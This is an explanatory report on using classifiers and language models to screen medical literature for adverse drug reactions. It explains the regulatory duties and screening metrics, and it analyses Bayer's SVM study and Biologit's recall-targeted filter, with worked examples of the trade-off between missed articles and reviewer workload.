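# Human review of AI literature screening in drug safety: recall, precision and reviewer workload

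## How the medical literature is screened for side effects, and how screening is measured

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines. It continues for as long as a medicine is on sale, because new safety problems often emerge only after approval. Doctors and patients report many suspected side effects directly to companies and regulators. Others appear in medical journals, for instance when a hospital team describes a single patient who fell ill after taking a drug. Screeners have to find these articles among others that mention the same drug for different reasons.

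Literature screening means deciding which retrieved articles contain safety information that needs further work. Traditionally, people have done this by reading titles and abstracts. Software now sorts the articles before people review them or while they do so. Some programs are classifiers, which assign each article to a category such as relevant or not relevant, usually based on a score. Others use a large language model (LLM), a general text model that a user can instruct in words to classify an article, summarise it or extract information from it.

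### The duty to monitor

In the European Union (EU), Directive 2001/83/EC requires the marketing authorisation holder, the company licensed to sell a medicine and legally responsible for monitoring its safety, to search the literature. Module VI of a set of guidelines called good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) explains how to do this. The EU's regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), has revised the module twice. The current version, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2017), took effect in November 2017. *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)* (Bahri, 2025) schedules a public consultation on the next revision for the last quarter of 2026. Until the new text arrives, EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) directs companies to follow the current module together with a newer international guideline, ICH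 E2D(R1), whose transition period ended on 18 September 2026.

Companies have some choice in where they search. The Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board's *Reports from the literature* requires a strategy for active monitoring and suggests large databases such as Medline and Embase. The board keeps no list of local journals, and what a company must monitor depends on the product, its uses and the territory. Searches are usually weekly. ProductLife Group's *Performing literature searches to meet vigilance requirements* describes weekly searches of one or two widely used databases, which the firm runs for its clients to meet the GVP recommendations.

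A company must submit a reportable case within 15 calendar days if the reaction is serious, and within 90 days if it is non-serious and occurred in the European Economic Area. "Serious" covers death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, birth defects and other events that doctors judge medically important. According to EMA's *Monitoring of medical literature and the entry of relevant information*, both deadlines are counted from "day zero", when the company becomes aware of a publication containing the minimum information for a report. If nobody opens an article, the count may never start, which is presumably why the rules govern searching as well as reporting.

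The United States imposes a similar duty. Ball and Dal Pan (2022) of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, cite regulations under which a reportable case may come from any source, foreign or domestic, including the scientific literature. D'Oosterlinck, Remy and colleagues (2023), in *BioDEX*, attribute companies' very broad searches to the heavy fines they face for missing reports. The FDA issued ICH E2D(R1) as final guidance in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Updated ICH Guidance for Postapproval Drug Safety Reporting*. US and European definitions are therefore now close, although each region still decides which cases companies must send.

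### One article, from search to signal

Suppose that doctors in Lyon publish a case report, in French, about a woman whose liver failed three weeks after she started an antibiotic. The route such an article would take is easiest to follow at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), because it runs its own monitoring service and publishes the procedures.

Screening starts with a search. EMA has outsourced this work to a contractor, whose staff search for each substance by its international name and synonyms, joined by "or". Under EMA's *Detailed guide regarding the monitoring of medical literature* (2015), they generally don't filter by language or safety-related sub-headings, because a filter might hide a case. As a result, the search returns many articles that merely discuss the drug. For example, a sample record in EMA's *Functionalities in support of the medical literature monitoring service*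 (2024) shows that a search for the diabetes medicine acarbose returned a paper on prescribing for fatty liver disease.

A reviewer then reads the title, citation, keywords and abstract on the day of the search or the next working day, and applies a published list of inclusion and exclusion criteria. Articles that fail are archived with the reason. In a real example from the 2024 manual, the search found an article on 25 August 2015, a reviewer decided on 26 August that it contained no valid report, and it was off the tracking sheet by 28 August. Most of what follows concerns this step because software seems likely to save the most reading here.

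The Lyon report survives. The contractor's staff check whether a second database has returned the same article, then order the full text and, in this case, a translation. With the full text in hand they can test whether the article supports an individual case safety report (ICSR), a structured report of a suspected adverse reaction in one patient, sent to a regulator's database. EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) sets four minimum criteria:

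- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter;
- at least one suspected medicine;
- at least one adverse event or reaction, or another notifiable observation such as an overdose or exposure during pregnancy.

An adverse event is any harmful or unwanted occurrence in a patient who took a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. The Lyon article meets all four criteria, with its authors as the reporters. A trial paper stating that 4% of 600 patients had raised liver enzymes would normally fail because no single patient is identifiable. If a required detail is missing but might exist, staff treat the article as a potential report and try to obtain that detail.

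The contractor then enters the case into EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions, which sends it to the national authorities and makes it available to the companies concerned. Companies divide the work differently. In the typical American process that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe, staff without clinical training flag possible events and map them to a standard vocabulary, and clinicians then review and refine the report before it goes out. Someone must also judge whether the event is serious and whether the product's label already lists it.

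The last step is to look across many reports for safety signals. A safety signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm that deserves investigation. EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) states that the agency's signal team examined 1,201 potential signals in 2025. About 27% came from screening the scientific literature, up from 22% the year before (the report dates the 27% figure to 2023, apparently by mistake). Only 33 of the 1,201, just under 3%, went to the EU's expert committee on medicine safety for assessment. National authorities contributed another 27, and 26 of the resulting 60 signals led to a recommendation to change the product information.

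Drug safety monitoring therefore uses the literature in two ways, as a source of single cases and as evidence for signals. The trial paper with the 4% figure would be useless as a source of single cases but possibly valuable as evidence for a signal. Anyone testing screening software has to define which kind of relevance they are measuring before the scores mean much.

### EMA's own monitoring service

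Many companies sell medicines containing the same old substances, and without coordination each would find the Lyon article and report it separately. EMA set up its service in 2015, under Article 27 of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, to stop that duplication. EMA's *Medical literature monitoring* lists 309 numbered groups of chemical substances and 100 of herbal ones. Substances that many companies sell get preference, and the budget limits how many groups are included. EMA's *Monitoring of medical literature and the entry of relevant information* (2026) describes the four databases the contractor searches: Embase, Medline, International Pharmaceutical Abstracts, and a database of complementary medicine that will receive no updates from January 2027.

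For substances on EMA's list, companies do not have to search the journals that EMA already searches. They are still responsible for searching all other journals, and for all substances not on the list.

Over its first ten years the service created more than 58,000 individual cases, or roughly 16 a day. It sent more than 101,000 ICSRs to EudraVigilance, because one case can generate follow-up reports. EudraVigilance received about 1.77 million post-marketing ICSRs from all sources in 2025 alone.

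These totals count output but not the articles that the contractor's staff read to produce it, so they cannot be used to calculate yield per article. EMA does post the screening result for each article, with the reason for any exclusion, in daily and monthly spreadsheets open to registered EudraVigilance users. A company could use these spreadsheets to calculate the yield for its own substances.

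### The measures

In place of a published yield, take an invented example. A company's searches return 10,000 articles, of which 200 are relevant. All the figures in it are illustrative. A classifier then sorts the 10,000 with this result:

| Illustration | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 190 (true positives, TP) | 980 (false positives, FP) | 1,170 |
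| Set aside by the software | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 8,820 (true negatives, TN) | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Five measures follow from the four inner cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of truly relevant articles that the screen finds | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 190 ÷ 200 = 95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged articles that are truly relevant | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 190 ÷ 1,170 = 16% |
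| Specificity | Share of irrelevant articles that the screen correctly sets aside | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 8,820 ÷ 9,800 = 90% |
| Prevalence | Share of relevant articles among all those retrieved | (TP + FN) ÷ all | 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2% |
| Workload reduction | Share of articles that nobody has to read | (TN + FN) ÷ all | 8,830 ÷ 10,000 = 88% |

The workload formula counts the ten missed articles as work saved, so a tool can improve its score by missing more. Workload reduction therefore means little unless it is reported with recall. The formula also counts articles, so it doesn't measure how many hours reviewers save.

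Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is worse still. Software that discarded all 10,000 articles would be 98% accurate but find no relevant articles. Many papers instead report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is about 0.28 here. Ball and Dal Pan use F1 for comparison and suggest that full automation would need a value close to 1. They caution that F1 does not suit every purpose, and that recall may matter most when looking for reportable cases.

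It may seem odd that a classifier with 95% recall and 90% specificity should be wrong about five of every six articles it flags. The cause is prevalence. Irrelevant articles outnumber relevant ones by 49 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them swamps the true finds. In general:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 2,000 of the 10,000 articles were relevant and the classifier's recall and specificity stayed the same, it would flag 1,900 relevant articles and 800 irrelevant ones, and precision would rise from 16% to 70%. A test set with an unusually large share of relevant articles will therefore make a tool's precision look higher than it would be in normal use. Recall and specificity vary less between collections, provided the articles are similar.

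All of these figures also depend on the reference standard, the set of decisions treated as correct when scoring the system. These are usually human judgements, and people disagree. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared safety reports that different people or organisations had filed from the same article and measured their agreement at an F1 of 72%. Their scoring was strict, counting two names for one reaction as a mismatch, and the reports concerned what to extract from an article, not whether to keep it. Even so, the result suggests that a tool may not always be wrong when it differs from the reference standard.

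The number of relevant articles in a test also affects how precisely it measures recall. Finding 190 of 200 relevant articles gives a recall of 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. Finding 19 of 20 also gives 95%, but the interval is about 76% to 99%. A test can include thousands of articles and still measure recall imprecisely if only a handful of them are relevant.

### Why a miss and a false alarm cost different things

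When a screen flags an irrelevant article, a reviewer spends a few minutes reading and discarding it, and the time lost grows with the number of such articles. The harm is greater if the reviewer also mistakes the article for a relevant one. Ball and Dal Pan point out that reports of events that were not adverse events add noise to the database and make real signals harder to detect.

When screening misses a relevant article, nobody reads it, and the company may fail in a legal duty without knowing it. The case may still reach the regulator another way, perhaps because the treating doctor reported it directly or another company's search found it, but no company can rely on that. Recall, as a percentage, counts every missed article equally, although some matter far more than others. Another report of a well-known rash adds little, but a single well-described case of a rare reaction could matter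 a great deal, because individual reports serve as the early warning for such reactions.

A classifier passes an article on as relevant if its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed articles but increases false alarms. Suppose the company in the illustration lowers its threshold until recall reaches 99% and specificity falls to 70%. The software now finds 198 relevant articles instead of 190, but false alarms rise from 980 to 2,940, or 245 more for each additional relevant article. Whether the benefit to patients justifies the extra staff time is a matter of judgement. When Ball and Dal Pan wrote, the FDA had not endorsed any numerical performance standard for such software.

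### Three ways to combine people and software

The same classifier can be nearly harmless or quite risky depending on what happens to the articles it scores low.

In the most cautious arrangement, the software only ranks the articles, and people still read them all. The workload reduction for the 10,000 articles in the illustration is therefore zero, and the software alone cannot lose a case. The ranking puts articles likely to describe a serious reaction first, which helps when a 15-day limit applies. Companies did this long before language models, using lists of words such as "life threatening". The remaining risk is that reviewers grow careless towards the end of the list.

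A company can take more risk by letting the software discard articles and having people read only the rest. This produces the large savings, because reviewers read 1,170 articles instead of 10,000. They can remove false alarms from the flagged articles, but they cannot recover the ten relevant articles that the software discarded, and they may make mistakes of their own. If they recognise 95% of the 190 relevant articles that reach them, the combined process finds about 180 of the original 200, a recall of 90%. Human review therefore protects against the software's misses only if someone also checks the discarded articles. Even checking a random sample may not reveal the misses, since a sample of 300 from the 8,830 discarded articles has about a 70% chance of containing none of the ten relevant ones.

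To catch more relevant articles, a person and the software can also each screen all the articles without seeing the other's answers, and another reviewer then resolves the differences. If each missed 5% of the relevant articles independently, both would miss only one in 400. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, since an adverse event that a tired reader overlooks in an abstract may well be hard for a classifier to detect too. Resolving the differences also takes work, and in the illustration most of the software's 980 false alarms would become disagreements. This arrangement saves labour only where the software replaces one of two human readers. The fair comparison is then with the original pair of readers, whose joint recall would first have to be measured.

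## Bayer's classifier trained on past reviewer decisions

The German drug company Bayer had an archive of more than 120,000 articles that its reviewers had already screened, and it wanted to know whether software could learn to repeat their decisions. *Machine learning approach to identify adverse events in scientific biomedical literature* (Wewering, Pietsch and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, which Bayer ran with Averbis, a software firm in Freiburg. The paper reports enough figures to reconstruct how many articles the software found, missed and wrongly flagged. Three of the six authors worked for Bayer, which funded the project, and the other three worked for Averbis, whose software they were testing.

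### What the reviewers saw and what the software saw

Bayer regularly downloads new articles from Embase and uses a large thesaurus of product names to pick out those that mention one of its medicines. Reviewers then mark an article as relevant if it mentions an adverse event that might be related to a Bayer product, which is a much wider definition than the test for an ICSR. Reviewers had marked 21,186 (17%) of the 123,458 articles in the archive as relevant. Bayer and Averbis trained the software on a random 90% of the articles and tested it on the other 12,348, of which 2,120 were relevant.

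The software received only each article's title, abstract, keywords and chemical registry numbers, because licensing restrictions made the full texts unavailable. The reviewers had more information, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. According to its methods section, they reviewed the full text of every publication, but according to its limitations section, they ordered the whole article only when the title and abstract were not enough to decide. The second account seems more likely, given the size of the archive. Either way, some of the decisions the software had to reproduce were based on information it did not have.

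The keywords helped the classifier. Embase adds indexing terms to its records, and the paper's sample record, for a review of aspirin-induced asthma, includes the term "adverse drug reaction". Articles are much easier to classify with that term than from an abstract alone, so a company that screens articles before Embase has indexed them shouldn't expect the same results.

### Drawing a boundary between word counts

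The software was a support vector machine (SVM), a fast and fairly old kind of classifier. An SVM works on numbers, so a program first has to convert each article. It splits the text into words, trims each word to its stem so that "reaction" and "reactions" count as one, and counts the stems. It counts title words separately because they may deserve extra weight. Each article becomes a list of thousands of counts, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

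Counting words discards their order. "The drug caused a rash and the cream cured it" has the same word counts as "the cream caused a rash and the drug cured it", but only the first describes a safety problem for the drug's maker. The method works as well as it does because articles about side effects tend to use different words from other articles.

During training, the SVM looks for a flat boundary that leaves the relevant articles on one side and the irrelevant ones on the other, with the widest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest articles. The outcome is a weight for every stem:

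score = constant + sum of (weight of stem × number of times it occurs)

A positive score means "relevant" and a negative one "not relevant". The program converts the distance from the boundary into a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each label. The two values add up to 1, so an article exactly on the boundary gets 0.5 for both.

In practice, no boundary fully separates relevant from irrelevant articles, so the usual form of SVM training allows articles on the wrong side but adds a penalty for each. By default, the penalty is the same for both kinds. Bayer's training set held 92,044 irrelevant articles and 19,066 relevant ones, a ratio of nearly five to one. Where the two kinds use similar words, the total penalty is therefore lowest when the boundary puts most of the doubtful articles on the "not relevant" side. A model trained on such data tends to err towards "not relevant", which reduces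 the company's workload but is the more harmful error for patients.

To balance the training set, the team randomly deleted irrelevant articles until 20,455 remained alongside all 19,066 relevant ones, then trained a second model. They left the share of relevant articles in the test set at its natural 17%, so balancing did not inflate the measured precision.

| | Trained on all data | Trained on balanced data |
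|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.557 | 0.840 |
| Precision | 0.730 | 0.499 |
| Relevant articles missed | 939 | 339 |
| False alarms | 438 | 1,786 |
| F1 for "relevant" | 0.632 | 0.626 |
| Overall F1 | 0.889 | 0.828 |

The numbers of misses and false alarms follow from the published rates and the size of the test set. For the balanced model, the full result is:

| Balanced model | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
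|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 1,781 | 1,786 | 3,567 |
| Set aside by the software | 339 | 8,442 | 8,781 |
| Total | 2,120 | 10,228 | 12,348 |

Balancing recovered 600 relevant articles but added 1,348 false alarms, a little over two for each article gained. Most safety departments would presumably accept that tradeoff. The test included 2,120 relevant articles, so the 95% confidence interval for recall is narrow, from about 82% to 86%.

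### Why F1 gives the wrong answer

Both F1 scores in the comparison are higher for the model that missed 939 articles than for the one that missed 339. The reason is easiest to see when the formula is written in counts:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The formula weights false positives and false negatives equally, which assumes that a miss is no worse than a false alarm. Under that assumption, the first model scores only slightly higher than the second.

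The overall F1 is even more misleading. Wewering and colleagues do not define it, but it matches accuracy to four decimal places in both models. The balanced model got 10,223 of the 12,348 decisions right, or 0.828. A program that marked every article "not relevant" would have got 10,228 right, five more than the balanced model, without finding any adverse events.

F2, a variant of F1 that treats recall as twice as important as precision, reverses the order, at about 0.58 for the first model and 0.74 for the balanced one. The factor of two is arbitrary, though, and a company would do better to decide how many false alarms it will read to avoid one miss. Wewering and colleagues emphasized the balanced model despite its lower F1 because their main aim was to miss nothing.

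### What each way of working would cost

If Bayer's reviewers read only the articles the balanced model flags, they would read 3,567 of the 12,348 test articles (29%), and about half of those would be relevant. They would miss 339 relevant articles, or 16% of the total relevant. This would cut their reading by 71%, but a department that has to report every valid case could hardly defend missing that many relevant articles.

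Recovering the relevant articles it missed means going through the discarded pile, and Wewering and colleagues suggest that reviewers could concentrate there. The pile holds 8,781 articles, about one in 26 of them relevant. If reviewers read both the pile and the flagged articles, they save no reading. If they read only the pile and let the flagged articles through unread, they save 29% of the reading, but 1,786 irrelevant articles go on to the next stage. Someone there would have to remove them, which would probably take more work per article than at screening.

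A classifier with the same recall and specificity would have lower precision where relevant articles are rarer. In the invented example of 10,000 articles with 200 relevant, it would find 168 of the relevant articles and miss 32. It would also wrongly flag about 1,711 others, so only one flagged article in eleven would be relevant. Reviewers would read 19% of the articles, a smaller share than at Bayer, but they would find far fewer relevant articles per hour.

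### The comparison with BERT

The team also tried neural networks, including BERT, a language model that uses each word's context, and two lighter versions of it, DistilBERT and AlBERT. Overall F1 scores were similar, between 0.85 and 0.88. DistilBERT and AlBERT had the highest precision, at 0.72, and the SVM had the highest recall, at 0.84. The SVM trained in 10 minutes, compared with 50 to 300 minutes for the others.

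The simpler method, the SVM, had higher recall, but the comparison may be unfair. Its recall of 0.84 comes from training on balanced data, and Wewering and colleagues do not state whether they also balanced the data for the neural networks. The networks' precision of 0.72 is close to the 0.73 that the SVM reached on unbalanced data. If the networks were trained on the full set, the difference in recall may come from the balancing and reveal little about the algorithms. The result also does not carry over to the much larger language models that companies test now.

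The team gave the SVM thesauri that link synonyms such as "pregnant" and "gestational", but this barely changed its performance, apparently because the more than 100,000 training articles already contained most of the variants.

### Sorting by confidence

Wewering and colleagues concluded that software could not yet replace the reviewers, because drug safety requires finding every relevant article. They proposed dividing the work by the software's confidence in its labels. Articles labelled relevant with high confidence would go straight to further processing, while reviewers would concentrate on those labelled with low confidence, whatever the label. This implies that articles confidently labelled "not relevant" would get no routine reading.

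How well the proposed system works depends on how close the 339 misses are to the classifier's decision boundary. If most are close, reviewers will catch them with little extra work. The paper does not report the misses by confidence or the number of articles that would fall into the doubtful group, so neither the system's recall nor its workload saving can be calculated. Many of the misses may be far from the boundary, because the team found that the main cause of errors was safety information that appeared only in the full text. If an abstract reports a drug's benefits but does not mention a liver injury described later in the article, the software may well discard the article with high confidence.

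The balanced model's confidence values were also unreliable as probabilities. At a threshold of 60%, the model had a recall of 80% and a precision of 54%, meaning that only 54% of the articles it rated at least 60% likely to be relevant were relevant. With reliable probabilities, that share would have been at least 60%.

Balancing probably contributes to this overconfidence, because the team kept only 22% of the irrelevant training articles. Suppose relevant articles outnumber irrelevant ones by nine to one in a group of similar articles from the balanced set, a share of 90%. Restoring the deleted articles would reduce that ratio to two to one, or 67%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports the same kind of damage in models built from decision trees, and finds that it grows steeply as the classes become more unequal. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues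 (2026) compared three balancing methods on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. None improved the models' ranking of patients by risk, and the predicted probabilities generally became less accurate.

Neither study involved text, so the size of the effect at Bayer is uncertain. But Andersen and colleagues also point out that moving the threshold of a well-calibrated model can often achieve the same gain in recall. Wewering and colleagues do not report a comparison with keeping all the data and lowering the threshold for "relevant". This would have been useful because that approach might have found as many articles without distorting the scores their proposed system relies on.

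### Past decisions as the reference standard

Every figure in this study measures agreement with past decisions by Bayer's reviewers. If a reviewer overlooked an adverse event and the software flagged the article, the test counted a false alarm. If the software missed the event too, the test counted a correct decision. The training data came from the same body of decisions, so the software could also have learned the reviewers' habitual mistakes, and the test would have counted those as correct.

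The effect on recall may be small. For example, if the reviewers had overlooked 5% of the relevant articles, the test set would contain about 112 more than the 2,120 they marked. True recall would be about 80% if the software missed all of these additional articles and about 85% if it flagged them all. The real error rate is unknown. Bayer re-checks a random selection of articles marked "not relevant", which could provide an estimate, but the paper does not give the results.

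Experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed on average 51% of them. Majority votes among seven students did slightly worse, because voting amplifies errors that most voters share. Bayer's reviewers were experts reading text, and 17% of their articles were relevant, so the 51% figure is a poor guide to their error rate. The experiments still weaken the assumption that adding reviewers will automatically correct labelling errors.

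Because the test set was a random tenth of the archive, its articles came from the same period as the training articles and concerned the same products. In daily use, the software would have to handle newly launched medicines and rules that had changed since the reviewers made their decisions. Testing it on articles published after the last training article would have come closer to those conditions.

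### After the study

Wewering and colleagues wrote that Bayer would build the tool into its literature review system. They expected software and reviewers together to come close to 100% correctness, but did not test the combination. Averbis' undated post about the study, *Talk the talk and walk the walk!*, reports this expectation as a result. On its product page, *AI assisted Pharmacovigilance and Adverse Event Management*, the firm promises that clients will need only 20% of their original workload to find between 1,500 and 30,000 relevant articles among about 150,000. Twenty per cent of 150,000 is 30,000, so finding 30,000 relevant articles would require every article read to be relevant, whereas precision in the Bayer test was 50%.

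Bayer does not appear to have published an account of the system in routine use. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, companies and researchers, published *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* in December 2025. Its table of publicly described systems in routine use lists two for literature surveillance, one at EudraVigilance and one at the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre Lareb, but none at a drug company. CIOMS adds that companies may rely largely on vendors' software that nobody has described in public. Bayer's absence from the table therefore doesn't show that it dropped the project. Bayer's later published work includes a study of MyGenAssist, an internal large language model, by Benaïche, a pharmacist at its French subsidiary, but that study was about documenting cases that had already come in.

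## Biologit's filter set to keep 99% of relevant articles

Bayer's balanced model set aside 83% of the irrelevant articles in its test but missed 16% of the relevant ones. Biologit, a Dublin company that sells literature-monitoring software, first fixed the share of relevant articles its filter should keep, then measured how much reading this would save. *Validation and Transparency in AI systems for pharmacovigilance* (Ohana, Sullivan and Baker, 2021) reports that with a target recall of 0.99 on articles about suspected adverse events, the filter removed 55% of irrelevant articles on average.

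At least two of the three authors have a commercial interest in the result. Baker signs *The Strategic Imperative to Solve the Local Literature Monitoring Problem* as Biologit's chief executive and co-founder, and slides from Biologit give a company email address for Ohana. This is no reason to think the figures are wrong, but a seller can unintentionally choose test articles that make its product look better.

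### From a recall target to a threshold

Developers usually derive a classifier's threshold from a recall target as follows:

1. Drug safety specialists label a set of articles that the classifier did not see in training. Suppose that 1,000 of them are relevant.
2. The classifier scores every article in the set.
3. The developer takes only the relevant articles and orders them from the highest score to the lowest.
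4. The score of the 990th article becomes the threshold. The ten relevant articles below it are the 1% that the developer has agreed to lose.
5. The developer applies the threshold to a second set of labelled articles and counts how many relevant and irrelevant ones fall below it.

The developer chooses the threshold without using the irrelevant articles. If many of them score as high as the lowest-scoring relevant articles, reviewers will have to read them, and the developer learns how many only after setting the threshold. The procedure also works when the scores are poor estimates of probability, as Bayer's were, because it uses only their order.

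Step 5 is the real test, because the developer chose the threshold to give 99% recall on the first set. Recall on other articles will differ, even if they are of the same kind, because the threshold depends on a handful of low-scoring articles. With 1,000 relevant articles in the first set, chance alone could leave the true recall between about 98.2% and 99.5%. With 100, the range is about 95% to 99.8%. Confirming 99% recall on the second set also takes many relevant articles.

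### The 10,000 articles again

The 55% is a specificity. Applied to the invented example of 10,000 articles, and assuming that the filter reaches its target exactly, it gives this result:

| Illustration | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to reviewers | 198 | 4,410 | 4,608 |
| Set aside by the software | 2 | 5,390 | 5,392 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

With the filter, reviewers read 54% fewer articles. But precision is only 4.3%, so they still read about 22 irrelevant articles for each relevant one, compared with 49 without the filter.

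The filter misses so few relevant articles that reviewers' lapses matter more. If reviewers recognise 95% of the relevant articles they read, they would find 190 of the 200 without the filter and about 188 with it.

The saving in reading depends on prevalence:

workload reduction = specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − recall) × prevalence

In a collection like Bayer's, where 17% of articles were relevant, the same filter would remove about 46% of all articles. If relevant articles were rarer, it would remove more, up to a limit of 55%. The 55% is an average, and the rate may vary widely between products. For example, a filter that removed 80% of irrelevant articles for one product and 30% for another would have the same average.

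Studies of screening software often report a related measure, work saved over sampling. Reading a random 99% of the articles would, on average, find 99% of the relevant ones and save 1% of the reading. Subtracting that 1% from the 54% leaves about 53%. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) points out that the normalised version of this measure, which runs from 0 when a tool removes no irrelevant articles to 1 when it removes them all, is the same as specificity. Biologit's 55% specificity can therefore be compared with normalised scores from other screening studies, provided that recall is the same and the articles are about equally hard to classify.

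Bayer's balanced model, applied to the same 10,000 articles, would leave reviewers 1,879 to read and miss 32 relevant ones. With Biologit's filter, reviewers would read 2,729 more articles and recover 30 of those 32, or about 90 irrelevant articles for each relevant one recovered. This gives a rough idea of the extra reading needed to raise recall from 84% to 99%, but it doesn't show whose software is better, because the two companies used different articles and different definitions of relevance.

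### What a lower target would buy

Ohana and colleagues describe the recall target as adjustable, so that a company can match it to its own tolerance of risk. Choosing a target sensibly requires the trade-off curve, which gives the share of irrelevant articles removed at each level of recall. A single point, 55% at 99%, does not determine the curve, but a common simplifying assumption fills in the rest. Suppose that the scores of relevant articles form a bell curve and those of irrelevant articles form another of the same width. For the filter to remove 55% at 99% recall, the two peaks must lie about 2.45 standard deviations apart, and then:

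specificity = Φ(2.45 − Φ⁻¹(recall))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The formula gives these illustrative figures for the 10,000 articles. Biologit measured only the pair at 99%, and the rest are calculated from it.

| Recall | Relevant articles missed | Articles to read | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
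| 90% | 20 | about 1,400 | 13% |
| 95% | 10 | about 2,200 | 8.5% |
| 98% | 4 | about 3,600 | 5.5% |
| 99% | 2 | about 4,600 | 4.3% |
| 99.5% | 1 | about 5,600 | 3.6% |

Lowering the recall target from 99% to 95% would halve the reading but miss eight more relevant articles. The number of false alarms for each additional relevant article found rises steeply as recall increases. It is about 90 between 90% and 95% recall, about 510 between 98% and 99%, and about 970 for the one article gained between 99% and 99.5%.

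Measured curves from other kinds of literature review vary in shape. In *Can Machine Learning Support the Selection of Studies for Systematic Literature Review* (2025), a support vector machine, the kind of classifier Bayer used, could exclude 33.9% of studies without losing a relevant one. A stricter threshold excluded 48.3%, but recall fell to 97.37%. Missing one of 38 relevant studies would give that recall, so the apparent trade-off may reflect a single missed article.

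*SciLitBench* (2026) tested groups of large language models that vote on whether to include a paper. The voting rule chosen to keep every relevant paper had a precision of 27.5%. Accepting 98% recall raised precision to 41.1%, so people would read about a third fewer abstracts. Lowering recall further to 95% reduced the share of abstracts left to read only from 6.3% to 5.7%. These were the best of several voting rules at each level of recall, so they would probably do slightly worse on new papers.

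On the *SciLitBench* curve, a company would have little reason to set recall below 98%. Under the bell-curve assumption, lowering recall from 98% to 95% would still save more than a third of the remaining reading. A safety department therefore needs the curve for its own articles to tell how much reading a 99% target would add.

### Why the recall achieved may differ from the target

The abstract of the Biologit study gives 99% as the target recall but does not report the recall achieved, so readers can easily mistake one for the other. IntuitionLabs, a firm that offers AI training to drug companies, warns in its guide *AI in Pharmacovigilance & Regulatory Literature Monitoring* (2026) that the study's result does not guarantee future recall.

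A gap can arise by chance or because the literature changes. A newly launched drug may cause reactions that doctors describe in words that were rare in the classifier's training data. A journal may publish case reports as letters without abstracts, leaving the software little more than a title to assess. Authors writing in a second language may describe a reaction without any of the usual phrases. In each case, the relevant articles score lower than earlier ones did, but the threshold stays the same.

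Under the bell-curve assumption, if the scores of relevant articles dropped by half a standard deviation, recall would fall from 99% to about 96.6%. The filter would miss seven of the 200 relevant articles instead of two. Reviewers would have 4,603 articles to read instead of 4,608, a difference too small to notice, so someone would have to read discarded articles to discover the loss.

A filter with an overall recall of 99% can also have much lower recall for some types of article from the start. Suppose that a tenth of the relevant articles in a test are letters without abstracts, and the filter finds 91% of those and 99.9% of the rest. Its overall recall is 99%, but a company whose products come up mainly in such letters would get a recall much closer to 91%.

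Lokker, Bagheri and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning to Refine the Identification of High-Quality Clinical Research Articles*, checked whether a recall target held on new articles. They were looking for methodologically sound clinical studies for a literature service at McMaster University in Canada, rather than for drug safety articles. They trained 204 models, considered only those with at least 99% recall on validation articles, and ran the one they chose on articles received between March and August 2022. Research staff who did not know the model's decisions appraised every article it flagged and a random quarter of those it rejected.

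The filter met its target or came close. The paper's abstract reports recall above 99% and specificity of 60% to 77%, but its summary box gives recall above 98%. The paper also counts as irrelevant 5,385 rejected articles that nobody appraised. Each relevant article found in the sampled quarter of rejections probably means about three more among these, so a recall figure that ignored them would be too high. Conditions were also favourable, because the new articles came through the service's usual search and its own staff judged them. A company that buys a filter trained on other companies' products should expect a larger gap between target and actual recall.

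### Public disclosure as a safeguard

Ohana and colleagues publicly release information about their system to earn trust and to control risk by discouraging misuse. Developers often call a document containing such information a model card. For example, a model card can warn a safety department that a filter is meant for abstracts from medical databases, not for conference posters or patient forums.

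*Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape*, a systematic review, says documentation of such systems should cover the origin of the data, the intended use, the model's limitations, the populations used for validation, the decision thresholds and any updates. For a literature filter, the validation "population" is a set of articles. A buyer would want to know which products the articles covered, which databases and years they came from, and how many were relevant. A vaccine maker, for example, would want to know before signing a contract if hardly any of them were about vaccines.

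The buyer also needs to know how the software will be used. According to the Biologit slides, it has "configurable levels of supervision". Overestimated recall does little harm if the software only ranks the articles, but a great deal if it discards them unread.

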